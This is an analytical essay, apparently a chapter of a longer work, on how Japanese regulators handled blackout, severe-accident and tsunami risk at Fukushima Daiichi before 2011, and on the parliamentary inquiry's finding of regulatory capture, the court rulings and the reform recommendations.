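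Since 2025 the government has reduced the role of outside advice and shortened the time for reviews. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to cut the advisory committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum, and the committee's narrower focus from November 2026 is consistent with that directive. The order also called for the NRC to decide on applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months. That deadline will leave staff less time for their own calculations, especially for new designs, where they may first have to adapt their computer codes to an unfamiliar coolant or fuel.

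## Japan before 2011: station blackout and the tsunami standard

The NRC made its own calculation for the Indian Point pipeline, though a poor one. Japan's regulators accepted the utilities' answers to several questions about Fukushima Daiichi and did little to test them. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators, switchboards and seawater pumps. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all electrical power, including from batteries, and Units 3 and 5 lost all alternating current. Operators could not keep the fuel cool, and it melted in three reactors. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

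In the two decades before 2011, Japan's regulators ruled out the possibility of long power cuts, left preparations for severe accidents to the utilities, relied on a tsunami standard that the industry helped write, and let a review of earthquake safety fall years behind.

### The blackout that designers could ignore

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, from both the grid and the plant's own generators. In August 1990 the NSC adopted a new design guide for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Under Guideline 27, designers did not need to consider a long blackout, because they could expect the transmission lines to be restored or the emergency generators to be repaired. After the accident, an NSC subcommittee made this guideline its first priority for revision, according to the NSC's 2012 summary of changes to its design guides.

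The NSC had an earlier chance to revise it. In 1991 it set up a working group on blackouts, made up of five experts and several outside participants, including employees of TEPCO and Kansai Electric, the utility for the Osaka region. An unofficial English translation of the group's report, posted in the online discussion *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, gives some of its reasons for taking up the subject. American risk studies had found that blackouts contributed heavily to the risk of core damage at some plants, and the United States had begun to regulate them. (The NRC's rule dates from July 1988, as the Atomic Energy Society of Japan notes.)

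In October 1992 the NSC's secretariat wrote to the utilities and asked them to "write a composition" on why the guideline need not cover blackouts longer than 30 minutes, as reported in The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). TEPCO replied that plants would be safe enough if operators managed them properly, and pointed to the reliability of the emergency power sources. Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low and saw no need to include it in the guideline. The working group's 1993 report, which included text that TEPCO had written, concluded that a serious blackout was unlikely, and the NSC left guideline 27 unchanged.

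The parliamentary inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC, 2012), gave two accounts of who made this request. In its English summary, it wrote that NISA had told the operators they need not consider a blackout and had then asked them for a rationale. In its full Japanese report, *国会事故調 報告書*, it attributed the request to the NSC and dated the NSC's conclusion to 1993. The Japanese version must be right, because NISA did not exist until 2001. The letter came from the NSC's secretariat, which in 1992 was part of the Science and Technology Agency. The English summary is right about the order of events, though. The NSC took its position in 1990 and asked for the reasons in 1992, during a review that was supposed to test that position.

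The utilities had the operating records, so it was reasonable to ask them about their generators. But the secretariat asked them to defend a conclusion, and their defence dealt with the wrong kind of failure. Suppose a plant loses the grid once in 20 years and each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a blackout happens once in 200,000 years. But if a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would cut off the grid and drown both generators, blackouts happen at least once in 1,000 years, however reliable the generators are otherwise.

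Fukushima Daiichi was vulnerable to this kind of common failure. At Unit 3, TEPCO had put the emergency generators and all the main switchboards, ordinary and emergency, on the first basement level of two adjoining buildings. The site's seven transmission lines ran along only three pylon routes, and the loss of a few substations could cut off outside power to every reactor.

The NSC did not publish the 1992 correspondence until 4 June 2012, although it had decided in August 2011 to release all its past papers. An official in the secretariat said the staff had forgotten about the correspondence. The NSC's chairman, Haruki Madarame, apologised and said it had been inappropriate to let power companies help draft the guideline.

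### Severe accidents left to the utilities

A severe accident is one that goes beyond what engineers designed the plant to handle and badly damages the fuel. After Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, regulators in several countries wanted plants to prepare for such accidents. In Japan, a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), the Common Issues Discussion Group, wrote in 1991 that accident management depended on the operators' "technical competency", or "knowledge base", and included improvised responses. The panel thought safety regulation should not prescribe the details.

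The panel had legal as well as technical reasons to prefer voluntary measures. When residents sued to have reactor licences revoked, the government had argued in court that the existing rules already made plants safe. People involved later told investigators that a new requirement might have implied that the rules were inadequate and the plants defective. Early risk assessments also seemed to make a requirement unnecessary. They estimated that core damage would occur about once in a million years per reactor, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) target for existing reactors was once in 10,000 years. Some participants asked whether Japan needed to do anything.

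In March 1992 the panel assigned station blackouts to accident management, and the measure it listed was to restore outside power or repair the diesel generators. Guideline 27 already allowed long blackouts to be ignored on the assumption that these repairs would be made, so the panel's measure added no new line of defence.

Over the next decade the utilities added equipment. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO connected the fire-protection pipes to the reactors to supply cooling water, installed stronger lines for venting steam from the containment, and laid cables so that neighbouring units could share power. Workers tried to use most of these additions during the 2011 accident.

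TEPCO's voluntary equipment was weak because nobody required it to meet the strict standards of reliability and earthquake resistance that regulations set for ordinary safety equipment, such as the emergency cooling pumps. NAIIC pointed out that operators would need the voluntary equipment only after the ordinary safety systems had failed, yet it was less robust than those systems and so likely to fail first. Sharing power between neighbouring units did not help Units 1 to 4, which lost their alternating current together. One air-cooled generator survived at Unit 6, and Unit 5 could draw on it. The workers who tried to vent the reactors had to trace the pipes by torchlight, using a manual with sections missing from its diagrams.

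The utilities had also prepared only for internal events, meaning equipment faults and human errors inside the plant. The government's own inquiry, the Investigation Committee, examined why in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report. In 1992 Japan had no established method for assessing the risk of accidents caused by earthquakes. But NSC experts studied an NRC report of December 1990 on five American plants. The report covered earthquakes and fires in detail at two of them, because such events could contribute heavily to core damage. At the Surry plant in Virginia, a very strong earthquake could break the welds that anchored the emergency power equipment.

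Shunsuke Kondo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, led the NSC's study of these assessments. He told the committee that his group had expected measures designed for internal faults to work after an earthquake too, as long as the plant did not go over a "cliff-edge". This was reasonable for moderate earthquakes, but a tsunami that overtops the site is such a cliff-edge. Kondo said that a later NSC panel on safety goals, which he chaired from 2001, never discussed tsunamis.

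Kondo had planned to bring in external events through the periodic safety review, a reassessment of each plant that utilities then carried out voluntarily. The first round covered internal events, and he wanted the second, ten years later, to cover earthquakes as well. But in 2002 NISA revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and the following year it made the reviews compulsory as part of its response. It also stopped receiving reports on risk assessment and accident management through the reviews and stopped checking the utilities' results itself, which removed the part of the process that might have exposed the gap. By 2005 its technical support organisation considered the methods for assessing earthquake risk to be maturing, so the excuse of 1992 was becoming harder to defend.

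### How the engineers' method works

Before 2002 Japan had no standard way to estimate the largest tsunami a nuclear plant might face. That year the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* provided a standard four-step method.

1. Engineers collect records of past tsunamis near the site and try to reproduce them on a computer. For each place on the coast they divide the recorded height by the calculated one. The geometric mean of these ratios must lie between 0.95 and 1.05, and their spread, a geometric standard deviation, must be below 1.45.
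2. They then place model earthquakes in the offshore zones where large ones are known to happen. Each model fault has a position, length, width, depth, angle and amount of slip, which together determine how far the sea floor rises or falls.
3. They calculate how the displaced water travels to the coast, varying the uncertain features of each fault, and keep the highest result.
4. Finally they allow for the tide, and check that the answer exceeds every tsunami in the historical record.

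The physics in the third step is well understood. A tsunami in water of depth d moves at about √(g × d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed is roughly 200 metres a second in water 4,000 metres deep, but only 10 metres a second in water 10 metres deep. The front of the wave slows first as it nears land, so the water behind catches up and the wave grows taller.

The third step is cautious because the engineers search for the worst case, and the results were on average about twice the historical heights. The second step is much less cautious, because the engineers need not assume a large earthquake in a part of the sea floor where the record contains none. Japan's written records of earthquakes on this coast are reasonably good for only about 400 years, which is short for a hazard that may return every 500 or 1,000 years.

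### Who wrote it and how NISA used it

The Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers wrote the tsunami standard. The subcommittee included university specialists in earthquakes and tsunamis, but more than half of its members worked for the power companies, their research institute or their affiliates, and the power companies paid for the research. The society says that the subcommittee deliberated for about two years. The Japan Electric Association then used the results as the basis for a chapter in its own guidelines on earthquake-resistant design.

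NAIIC called the procedure opaque and found that NISA had made the tsunami method its standard tool without examining the contents. NISA also carried out its tsunami reviews in private and kept no records of them, so nobody outside the agency could tell what, if anything, it thought was wrong with the method. By contrast, when the NRC endorsed NEI 18-04, its staff published a list of clarifications that outsiders could read and dispute.

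Because the industry held a majority on the subcommittee, NISA had more reason than usual to do its own check of the subcommittee's choice of earthquakes. That majority does not prove that the industry skewed the results. The university members had their own reputations to protect, and many seismologists of the time would have chosen the same earthquakes.

### Six metres or sixteen

In July 2002, five months after the engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. The assessment covered "tsunami earthquakes", which produce far larger waves than their shaking would suggest. One in 1896 killed about 22,000 people on the coast north of Fukushima. The headquarters concluded that a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along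 the trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one.

They calculated the odds from three such earthquakes in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

1 − e^(−30/133) = 0.20.

Each one breaks about a quarter of the trench's length. Any given stretch should therefore have one about every 530 years, which gives a chance of about 6 per cent in 30 years.

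The assessment contained no wave heights because it did not specify a fault model. TEPCO calculated the heights in 2008 by moving a model of the 1896 earthquake south to the trench off Fukushima and running it through the civil engineers' procedure. The table gives the heights at Fukushima Daiichi above the plant's reference sea level.

| Year | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Original licence, from a tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
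| February 2002 | Engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| July 2002 | Government's long-term assessment | None given |
| 2008 | TEPCO's calculation with an 1896-type earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Engineers' method with updated data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The tsunami itself | About 13 m at the coast |

The seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors stood on ground 4 metres above sea level, and the buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood at 10 metres. NAIIC's cross-section of the plant shows the 2011 floodwater reaching 14 metres. After the 2002 calculation, TEPCO raised some pump motors high enough for a 5.7-metre wave, with almost no margin.

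The estimates of 6.1 and 15.7 metres came from essentially the same equations but different decisions about where a large earthquake could happen. A regulator could have checked TEPCO's computer model line by line and still have missed the problem. NISA could have found it just by asking what would happen if the government's own seismologists were right.

In July 2008 a TEPCO executive, Sakae Muto, decided against building defences based on the new figure and had the company ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. According to Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* (2026), managers deferred tsunami measures during this period, as the later criminal investigation and trials revealed.

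### The defence that the science was unsettled

TEPCO and the regulators could fairly say that experts disagreed. The Investigation Committee interviewed several seismologists about their views before 2011, and their answers were largely consistent. Almost nobody expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench, because a widely accepted theory held that such earthquakes occur only in places like Chile and Alaska, where the sinking plate is younger. Many also assumed that earthquakes repeat past patterns, which implied a maximum of about magnitude 7.5 off Fukushima, as in 1938.

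Opinion was split on where tsunami earthquakes could strike. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a leading seismologist, thought they could strike anywhere along the trench, because four centuries of records were too short to rule out any part of it. Others expected them only where they had struck before. The 2011 earthquake fitted neither view well. It seems to have combined a rupture near the trench with another closer to land, and Shimazaki later withdrew part of his theory about how such earthquakes arise.

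The rest of the government was hesitant too. The 2002 assessment included a warning about the limits of its data at the request of the Cabinet Office's disaster officials. The Central Disaster Management Council, which decides what emergencies Japan plans for, then convened an expert panel. At the panel's second meeting, many members argued that it should also consider places without a recorded earthquake. Its final report in 2006 nevertheless left out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The secretariat explained that including an earthquake created a legal duty to draw up plans, so it needed firm evidence and a usable fault model to include one.

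Engineers abroad also respected the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method. An NRC report on tsunami hazards described it in 2009, and the IAEA cited it as an example of national practice in a guide published in December 2011, nine months after the accident. This is good evidence that the calculations were sound, but weaker evidence for the choice of earthquakes off Fukushima, which foreign readers had little reason to examine. The society has acknowledged that TEPCO's assumed wave height came from its method, and that the engineers and researchers involved were criticized for it.

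Japan's Supreme Court accepted another part of the defence in June 2022, when it ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the tsunami TEPCO calculated in 2008 would probably not have stopped the actual one, which came from a much larger earthquake and struck the site from a different direction. That may well be true of a wall, but the argument is less convincing for watertight doors, or for batteries and switchboards on higher ground, which protect a plant whichever direction the water comes from.

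NAIIC argued that a company responsible for a reactor must manage any dangerous natural event it cannot rule out, even when scientists cannot predict it in detail. It thought TEPCO should have started work at once instead of commissioning more research. The disaster council's caution makes more sense than TEPCO's, because the council was planning for whole coastlines, while TEPCO had to protect only one site, where it already knew that flooding could lead to a meltdown.

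TEPCO also used the uncertainty to produce a low probability estimate. After 2002 the civil engineers began a study of tsunami probabilities using a logic tree, in which analysts give each rival theory a weight and average the results. The tree included both views of where tsunami earthquakes could happen. TEPCO used this work to estimate that a wave higher than its design height would occur about once in 10,000 years, and concluded that the risk was not high.

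That conclusion is hard to defend even if the estimate was right. A wave above the design height could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage. If most such waves did so, tsunamis alone would cause core damage as often as the IAEA's target allowed for all causes, once in 10,000 years. They would also be about 100 times as dangerous as all the internal faults for which the utilities had prepared. The estimate itself was also doubtful. NAIIC judged the procedure behind it unfair, and the government's assessment implied that a tsunami earthquake would occur off any given stretch of coast about once in 530 years. Some of those earthquakes would have sent smaller waves to the plant, but the gap between the two estimates is still large.

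### The earthquake re-evaluation

The NSC revised its guide on earthquake-resistant design in September 2006, and NISA told every utility to check its existing plants against it. The new guide also required plants to keep their safety functions in any tsunami that could reasonably be expected, even very rarely, during their working lives. It gave no tsunami height, so each utility had to work one out.

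TEPCO had designed the first three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s for a peak ground acceleration of 265 gal, about 27 per cent of gravity. Under the new guide, it more than doubled the figure, to 600 gal.

According to TEPCO, it submitted an interim report on Unit 5, chosen to represent the site, in March 2008 and reports on the other five units in June 2009. NISA accepted the Unit 5 report, for which TEPCO had checked only the reactor building and seven of the unit's many safety-related pieces of equipment and piping. The later reports were similarly limited.

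TEPCO left tsunamis for the final report, as it had said publicly it would. It had told the government that the report would be ready by June 2009, but managers internally postponed it to January 2016. Until it submitted the report, TEPCO did not have to show NISA how the plant would cope with a tsunami under the new guide.

The earthquake work stalled as well. TEPCO's unfinished calculations had already shown that the plant needed many reinforcements, but by March 2011 the company had made none at Units 1, 2 and 3. NISA also knew that reinforcement was necessary and urgent, but it treated the re-evaluation as voluntary work by the utilities and allowed the delay without comment. TEPCO postponed its report by more than six years without any public decision by NISA, whereas Davis-Besse's owner had needed the NRC's agreement to postpone an inspection by seven weeks.

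It is disputed whether the missing reinforcements made a difference in the accident. TEPCO blamed the tsunami and said it had found almost no earthquake damage to important safety equipment. NAIIC thought the shaking might have caused a small leak of cooling water at Unit 1, and noted that nobody could enter the containment to check.

### What the regulators knew, and when

Documents disclosed in later lawsuits show that in August 2002, within weeks of the government's assessment, NISA officials asked TEPCO to calculate the effect of a possible large tsunami off Fukushima. TEPCO resisted, and the officials let the company defer the question to its probabilistic studies. TEPCO did not produce the calculation until six years later, and in the meantime NISA did not insist on it or do it itself.

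NISA had taken part in a study group with the utilities, and by 2006 both it and TEPCO understood that a tsunami that rose above the level of the site would cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and that a wave above the civil engineers' estimate could stop the seawater pumps and damage the core. According to NAIIC, they also recognised that they had no grounds for calling a wave above the site level sufficiently unlikely. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off countermeasures but gave it no clear instructions.

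The NSC also knew that Japan had provided for only the first three of the five layers of protection that the IAEA describes for a nuclear plant. The fourth layer deals with severe accidents and the fifth with emergency measures for the public. NISA had also learned of measures that the United States adopted after the attacks of September 2001 to deal with a total loss of power, but it did not pass them on to the utilities.

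Meanwhile, geologists had been studying sand that a tsunami left far inland after the Jogan earthquake of 869. In September 2009 TEPCO told NISA that a similar earthquake could send a wave of more than 8 metres to Fukushima Daiichi. Such a wave would not have reached the reactor buildings, but it was twice as high as the ground the pumps stood on. NISA still did not order any protection for the pumps.

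TEPCO did not tell NISA about its highest tsunami estimate, 15.7 metres, for almost three years, so NISA did lack information on that point. In early 2011 the government's seismologists were preparing a new edition of their assessment that covered the Jogan earthquake. On 3 March TEPCO asked the science ministry, which acted as their secretariat, to change passages that might suggest such earthquakes had happened often. The ministry agreed to consider clearer wording. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

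## The Japanese parliamentary inquiry's finding of regulatory capture

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry into the Fukushima accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In July 2012 his commission, NAIIC, traced the accident to the years before 2011, when the regulators had been captured by the companies they were supposed to supervise. The commission had strong evidence that the utilities tried to weaken and delay regulation, but its explanation of why the regulators gave way is less settled and differs between the English and Japanese versions of its report.

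### The commission and its powers

The law creating NAIIC took effect on 30 October 2011, and the Diet appointed its ten members on 8 December. Eight of Kurokawa's nine colleagues were a seismologist, a physician specialising in radiation, a former chief prosecutor, a chemist, a former diplomat, a science journalist, a law professor and a designer of social systems. The ninth, Reiko Hachisuka, headed the society of commerce in Okuma, one of the plant's host towns, and was living in temporary housing as an evacuee.

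In six months NAIIC held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. The full Japanese report gives the number of people as a running total, which may count the same person more than once. The commission also called 38 witnesses to its 19 public meetings, surveyed more than 10,000 residents and some 2,400 plant workers, and made over 2,000 requests for documents to TEPCO, the regulators and others.

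Most of those requests were voluntary, but the law also let NAIIC demand documents, and it did so for 13 items. According to NAIIC's English summary, it had to use this power to get NISA's papers on the blackout guideline because NISA had not responded to several requests. NAIIC could also have asked the two houses of the Diet to use their investigative powers, but it never did because every witness it needed cooperated.

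### Two versions of the claim

NAIIC's English summary states that the "lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'" and in the postponement of relevant regulations. On this account, the regulators knew too little to stand up to the industry, which is close to what scholars call capture by information.

The Japanese text is broader. It attributes the capture to "lack of expertise and other reasons", and adds that the regulators served the utilities' interests and avoided direct responsibility by letting the utilities delay regulation or act voluntarily. Elsewhere it gives two of the other reasons: the regulators wanted to avoid losing lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe, and NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to a notice in the global edition of the English summary, the Japanese version prevails where the two differ. The English sentence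 is therefore a poor guide to the finding when quoted alone, as it often is.

The commission described the result as a reversal of roles. TEPCO used its superior information and close ties with the ministry to press for delays and softer standards, and the regulators ended up supporting what TEPCO wanted.

### How much did expertise matter?

The heads of both safety bodies acknowledged shortcomings in their testimony to NAIIC. Nobuaki Terasaka, who led NISA in March 2011, had left the prime minister's office for his agency soon after the accident began. He explained that he was an administrator by background and had judged his technical knowledge to be weak. Haruki Madarame, the NSC's chairman, admitted that his commission's safety guides were defective and apologised. Plants had been licensed under a 1964 siting guide, and the "hypothetical accident" that applicants were to consider under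 it released far less radioactivity than Fukushima Daiichi did.

Japanese ministries commonly move officials from post to post every few years, and NISA's staff moved between the agency and the rest of its ministry. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the U.S. NRC, told NAIIC that the NRC consisted mainly of specialists who spent their careers on nuclear safety. NAIIC contrasted them with officials trained by rotation, who it thought had been of little use in the emergency.

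This is good evidence that NISA was badly prepared for an accident. It is weaker evidence about the decisions of the previous 20 years, because we can infer little from Terasaka's background about the engineers who worked under him. The decisions themselves are better evidence. For example, NISA adopted the civil engineers' tsunami method without examining it. But a lack of knowledge can't explain why NISA did nothing after 2006, when it understood that a tsunami above the level of the site would cut off all power.

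Even if NISA knew enough to worry about the plant, a lack of expertise may still have made it harder to overrule TEPCO. NISA would have had to specify what the company should build and by when, and defend that decision against engineers who knew the plant far better. NAIIC concluded that the regulators lacked the competence to overcome the industry's resistance.

### The federation and what it wanted

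The utilities conducted much of that argument through FEPC, their federation. From about 2010, the regulators followed other countries in moving towards compulsory measures against severe accidents, and FEPC lobbied to slow them down. NAIIC found that, in negotiations, the industry repeatedly sought to prevent new rules from causing trouble in court or requiring changes to existing reactors that would reduce their generating time.

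The industry, like the government in the early 1990s, feared that a new requirement would make the existing plants look unsafe and lead to lawsuits. NAIIC accused the regulators of working with TEPCO to reduce this legal risk, and of uncritically accepting in full the regulatory models that FEPC proposed. According to the commission, the two sides looked for compromises on the understanding that no existing reactor would have to stop operating.

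TEPCO's management of risk followed the same pattern. NAIIC found that the company treated new tsunami research as increasing the risk to its business, since the findings might lead to expensive work, a shutdown or a defeat in court. TEPCO should have concluded from them that a damaging tsunami was more likely than it had thought. The company later conceded much of this. In October 2012 its reform task force acknowledged that managers had feared new severe-accident measures would alarm local people, strengthen lawsuits and lead to demands that reactors stop until the work was finished. The admission supports the commission's account, since TEPCO had little to gain from making it.

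This is a fairly strong case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public interest is clear enough, because Japan had provided for only three of the IAEA's five layers of protection. The FEPC papers show what the industry intended. That the industry caused the delay is harder to prove, because the same lawsuits would have embarrassed the regulators, who might have moved slowly even if FEPC had never approached them.

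### Lobbying over radiation limits

NAIIC's chapter on organisations also covers limits on radiation exposure. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends such limits, and most countries base their rules on its recommendations. Stricter limits can cost utilities money, for instance by requiring more protection for their workers. Hisako Sakiyama, the physician on NAIIC, described what the inquiry found in FEPC's files in *What was clarified by The National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident*.

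One document recorded that the ICRP's 2007 recommendations had met all of the utilities' requests. Others described the research the industry hoped to encourage. The utilities expected substantial deregulation if scientists could show that the harm from repeated small doses did not accumulate. Sakae Muto, the TEPCO executive who had postponed the tsunami defences in 2008, wanted the company to watch research trends so that "bad researchers" did not take over the field. For many years, FEPC had also paid the travel expenses of Japanese ICRP members through the Radiation Effects Association.

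Nobuo Ikeda, the president of a Japanese policy institute, disputed this part of the finding in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?*. He knew of no researcher who had presented flawed science because of such pressure, and he thought most radiation biologists considered the ICRP's recommendations too strict. He thought NAIIC had assumed the limits were too lax without checking the science. He blamed an overcautious reading of the limits for keeping people from their homes, and thought the evacuation did more harm than the radiation.

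The scientific dispute is mainly about doses below 100 millisieverts, or 10 rem. Sakiyama relied on a study of 86,611 survivors of the atomic bombs, which found that the risk of dying from a solid cancer rose in proportion to the dose, by 42 per cent per gray. For X-rays and gamma rays one gray is equivalent to 1,000 millisieverts, so a dose of 100 millisieverts would raise the risk by about

0.42 × 0.1 = 0.042, or 4 per cent.

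An increase that small is difficult to detect among the other causes of cancer. A government working group emphasised this when it defended an evacuation limit of 20 millisieverts a year. Sakiyama rejected this argument. She held that studies of the survivors, nuclear workers, people living along a contaminated Soviet river and children who had CT scans proved that doses below 100 millisieverts carry a risk of cancer.

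FEPC's papers prove that it wanted weaker limits and paid to stay close to the people who recommended limits, but not that it got its way. A lobbyist's report that all its requests were met has the same weakness as Olney's 1892 letter about the railroad commission, since both come from someone with an interest in the result. There is also no agreement on which limit would have served the public best. FEPC's lobbying over these limits did not contribute to the flooding of the plant.

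### Belief in safety and the promoting ministry

Other inquiries put less emphasis on capture. The table draws on Gifu Prefecture's comparison of the four main inquiries, prepared for a review of its own disaster planning.

| Investigation | Chair | Final report | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, a private think tank | Koichi Kitazawa, former head of a government science agency | February 2012 | About 300, none from TEPCO, which refused |
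| TEPCO | Masao Yamazaki, a former vice-president of the company | June 2012 | About 600, mainly its own emergency staff |
| NAIIC | Kiyoshi Kurokawa | July 2012 | 1,167, as a running total |
| The government's Investigation Committee | Yotaro Hatamura, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo | July 2012 | More than 750 |

The Investigation Committee, which the Cabinet set up in May 2011, chose not to pursue questions of blame. It concluded that the utilities and the government did not see the danger as real because they believed that severe accidents did not happen in Japan. The private commission also treated this "safety myth" as central, and the myth made it awkward for the industry and the ministry to announce improvements. TEPCO's own report mostly blamed a tsunami larger than anyone had expected. A decade later, the private commission's successors returned to the subject in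 Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022). Its closing chapter, Suzuki's *Conclusion* (2026), includes whether regulation had since overcome the myth among the main questions.

If the officials sincerely believed the plants were safe, the industry had no need to capture them. Terasaka gave this view some support when he told NAIIC that people at NISA had thought an accident would not happen, or was extremely unlikely. The belief would explain why nobody in the early 1990s pressed for protection against a long blackout. It explains the later years less well, because by then NISA had discussed with TEPCO exactly how a flood could destroy the reactor core. NAIIC concluded that regulators and the industry kept up the belief partly because abandoning it could have stopped reactors. That is plausible, but people often come to believe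 what it suits them to say, and no document can show how many people on either side had come to believe the plants were safe.

The conflict of interest inside the government is a more serious alternative explanation to capture by the utilities. The best example is in NAIIC's own chapter on emergency planning. In 2006 the NSC began to revise its guide on protecting residents to adopt international standards. NISA objected because it feared that the change would make residents anxious and disrupt a government plan to burn fuel containing plutonium in ordinary reactors. The NSC could not persuade NISA that residents would benefit, and in effect dropped the change. Its members kept discussing the subject in study groups, and were about to start a formal revision when the accident happened.

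NAIIC traced this objection to NISA's own concerns about government policy. A ministry that has promised to expand nuclear power has reason to avoid alarming the public, whether or not a utility asks it to. In another case, after an earthquake struck the Niigata coast near TEPCO's largest plant in 2007, NISA itself tried to introduce planning for an earthquake and a nuclear accident happening together. Other national bodies and some local governments near nuclear plants resisted, largely because of the extra work, and NISA could not overcome their opposition.

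These cases suggest that moving NISA out of the ministry would have removed only one cause of delay. The utilities would still have had better information and a strong motive to use it, and local governments would still have disliked the burden. The cases are consistent with the finding of capture, though, because TEPCO's influence depended partly on the same ministry.

### "Made in Japan"

Kurokawa gave a different explanation in his preface to the English summary. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and said its fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including obedience, reluctance to question authority and "groupism". He wrote that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had been in charge.

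Readers of the Japanese report found no such passage. As Ikeda pointed out, its preface traces the capture to politicians, officials and businesses pursuing nuclear power together as national policy, under nearly 50 years of rule by one party. It also criticises employers who hired graduates in yearly batches, promoted them by seniority and kept them for life, which taught ambitious people to follow precedent and protect their organisation. It mentions the mindset of people who took all this for granted, but it mostly describes institutions, which a government can change more easily than a culture.

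Ikeda agreed that the utilities had captured the government and that TEPCO had been grossly negligent. He objected to the cultural explanation because regulatory capture is an economic concept that applies in any country, and because American utilities lobby even harder and often sue their regulator. He argued that if the cause were unique to Japan, other countries could assume their own plants were safe.

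Comparisons with other plants support him. The NRC let Davis-Besse run with a corroding reactor head, though Americans are not known for reluctance to question authority. Within Japan, Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above sea level, and the site survived a tsunami about as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi. Both plants were run by Japanese managers, so a shared national culture does not explain the difference. Kurokawa's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his statement in the same preface that the report harshly criticizes numerous individuals, since people who could hardly have acted otherwise deserve less criticism.

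### What the courts decided

Evacuees who sued the state had to prove a narrower claim than NAIIC had made. Under Japanese law, the state is liable for failing to use a regulatory power if the failure was extremely unreasonable given the power's purpose. The plaintiffs must also show that using the power would have prevented the harm.

Lower courts disagreed on whether the state was liable. In March 2017 the district court in Maebashi became the first to hold the state liable along with TEPCO. Four high court rulings, in cases involving about 3,700 plaintiffs, later went to the Supreme Court together. Three had gone against the state and one in its favour. On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three votes to one.

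The majority decided the case on causation, because it thought the sea wall TEPCO would probably have built would not have stopped the 2011 tsunami. It therefore did not need to decide whether the government's 2002 earthquake assessment had obliged the regulators to act, or whether their failure to act was unlawful.

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He considered the assessment reliable enough to require action, and thought the state should have used its powers to make TEPCO protect the plant. The company could have made important buildings and rooms watertight while it planned or built a sea wall, and he thought this would probably have prevented the accident. Miura's argument seems stronger on this point, because engineers already knew how to seal doors and openings against water. The majority replied in effect that a sea wall was the normal remedy before 2011, so a court should not assume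 that regulators would have demanded more.

As that reply shows, the more modest the precautions that regulators and companies were used to, the harder it is for victims to prove that an order would have helped, which is an odd feature of the legal test. In March 2023 the high court in Sendai, ruling on a separate suit by Iwaki residents, found that the minister had committed a serious breach of duty by not ordering tsunami defences. It still rejected the claim against the state because it could not be certain that the order would have prevented the accident.

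The Supreme Court's 2022 judgment neither confirms nor contradicts NAIIC's finding of regulatory capture. The court considered what would have happened if officials had acted, whereas capture concerns why they did not. A captured regulator could escape liability because no order it might have given would have prevented so large an accident, and an honest regulator could be liable for a bad mistake. The judgment does, however, count against the commission's broader statement that the accident was clearly "manmade".

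### A new regulator and a parliament to watch it

NAIIC made seven recommendations. It warned that renaming the regulators or replacing their leaders would achieve little, and set out five criteria for a new body in its fifth recommendation:

- **Independent**: separate from the utilities, from politics and from the parts of government that promote nuclear power.
- **Transparent**: obliged to report its decisions to the Diet, keep minutes of its dealings with utilities, politicians and promoting ministries, and publish them. Utilities should have no part in its decisions.
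- **Professional**: staffed to international standards, with exchanges with foreign regulators and an advisory body of experts. A "no-return rule" should stop officials from going back to the ministries they came from, without exception.
- **Consolidated**: able to take decisions and direct an emergency from one place.
- **Proactive**: expected to keep up with new knowledge and keep reforming itself, under the Diet's supervision.

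The no-return rule most directly addresses the problem of staff rotation. An official who expects to go back to a ministry that promotes nuclear power has to consider how colleagues there will judge a shutdown. The rule also gives staff a reason to spend years learning about reactors, but only if the agency can offer them a whole career.

Excluding the utilities from decisions is harder to reconcile with the new regulator's need for their designs, operating records and test results. NAIIC's fourth recommendation asked the government to set rules for its dealings with the utilities and to disclose what passed between them, so that the utilities could no longer approach the regulators privately through FEPC. Minutes would have helped with the tsunami reviews, which NISA held in private and without records, but they would be less useful if nobody present knew how to check a misleading calculation.

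The sixth recommendation dealt with the industry's fear of changes to existing reactors. NAIIC wanted new rules to apply to old plants as a matter of principle, but recognised that this could discourage regulators from writing new ones. It therefore asked for a clear line between reactors that must close and those for which a second-best remedy would be enough.

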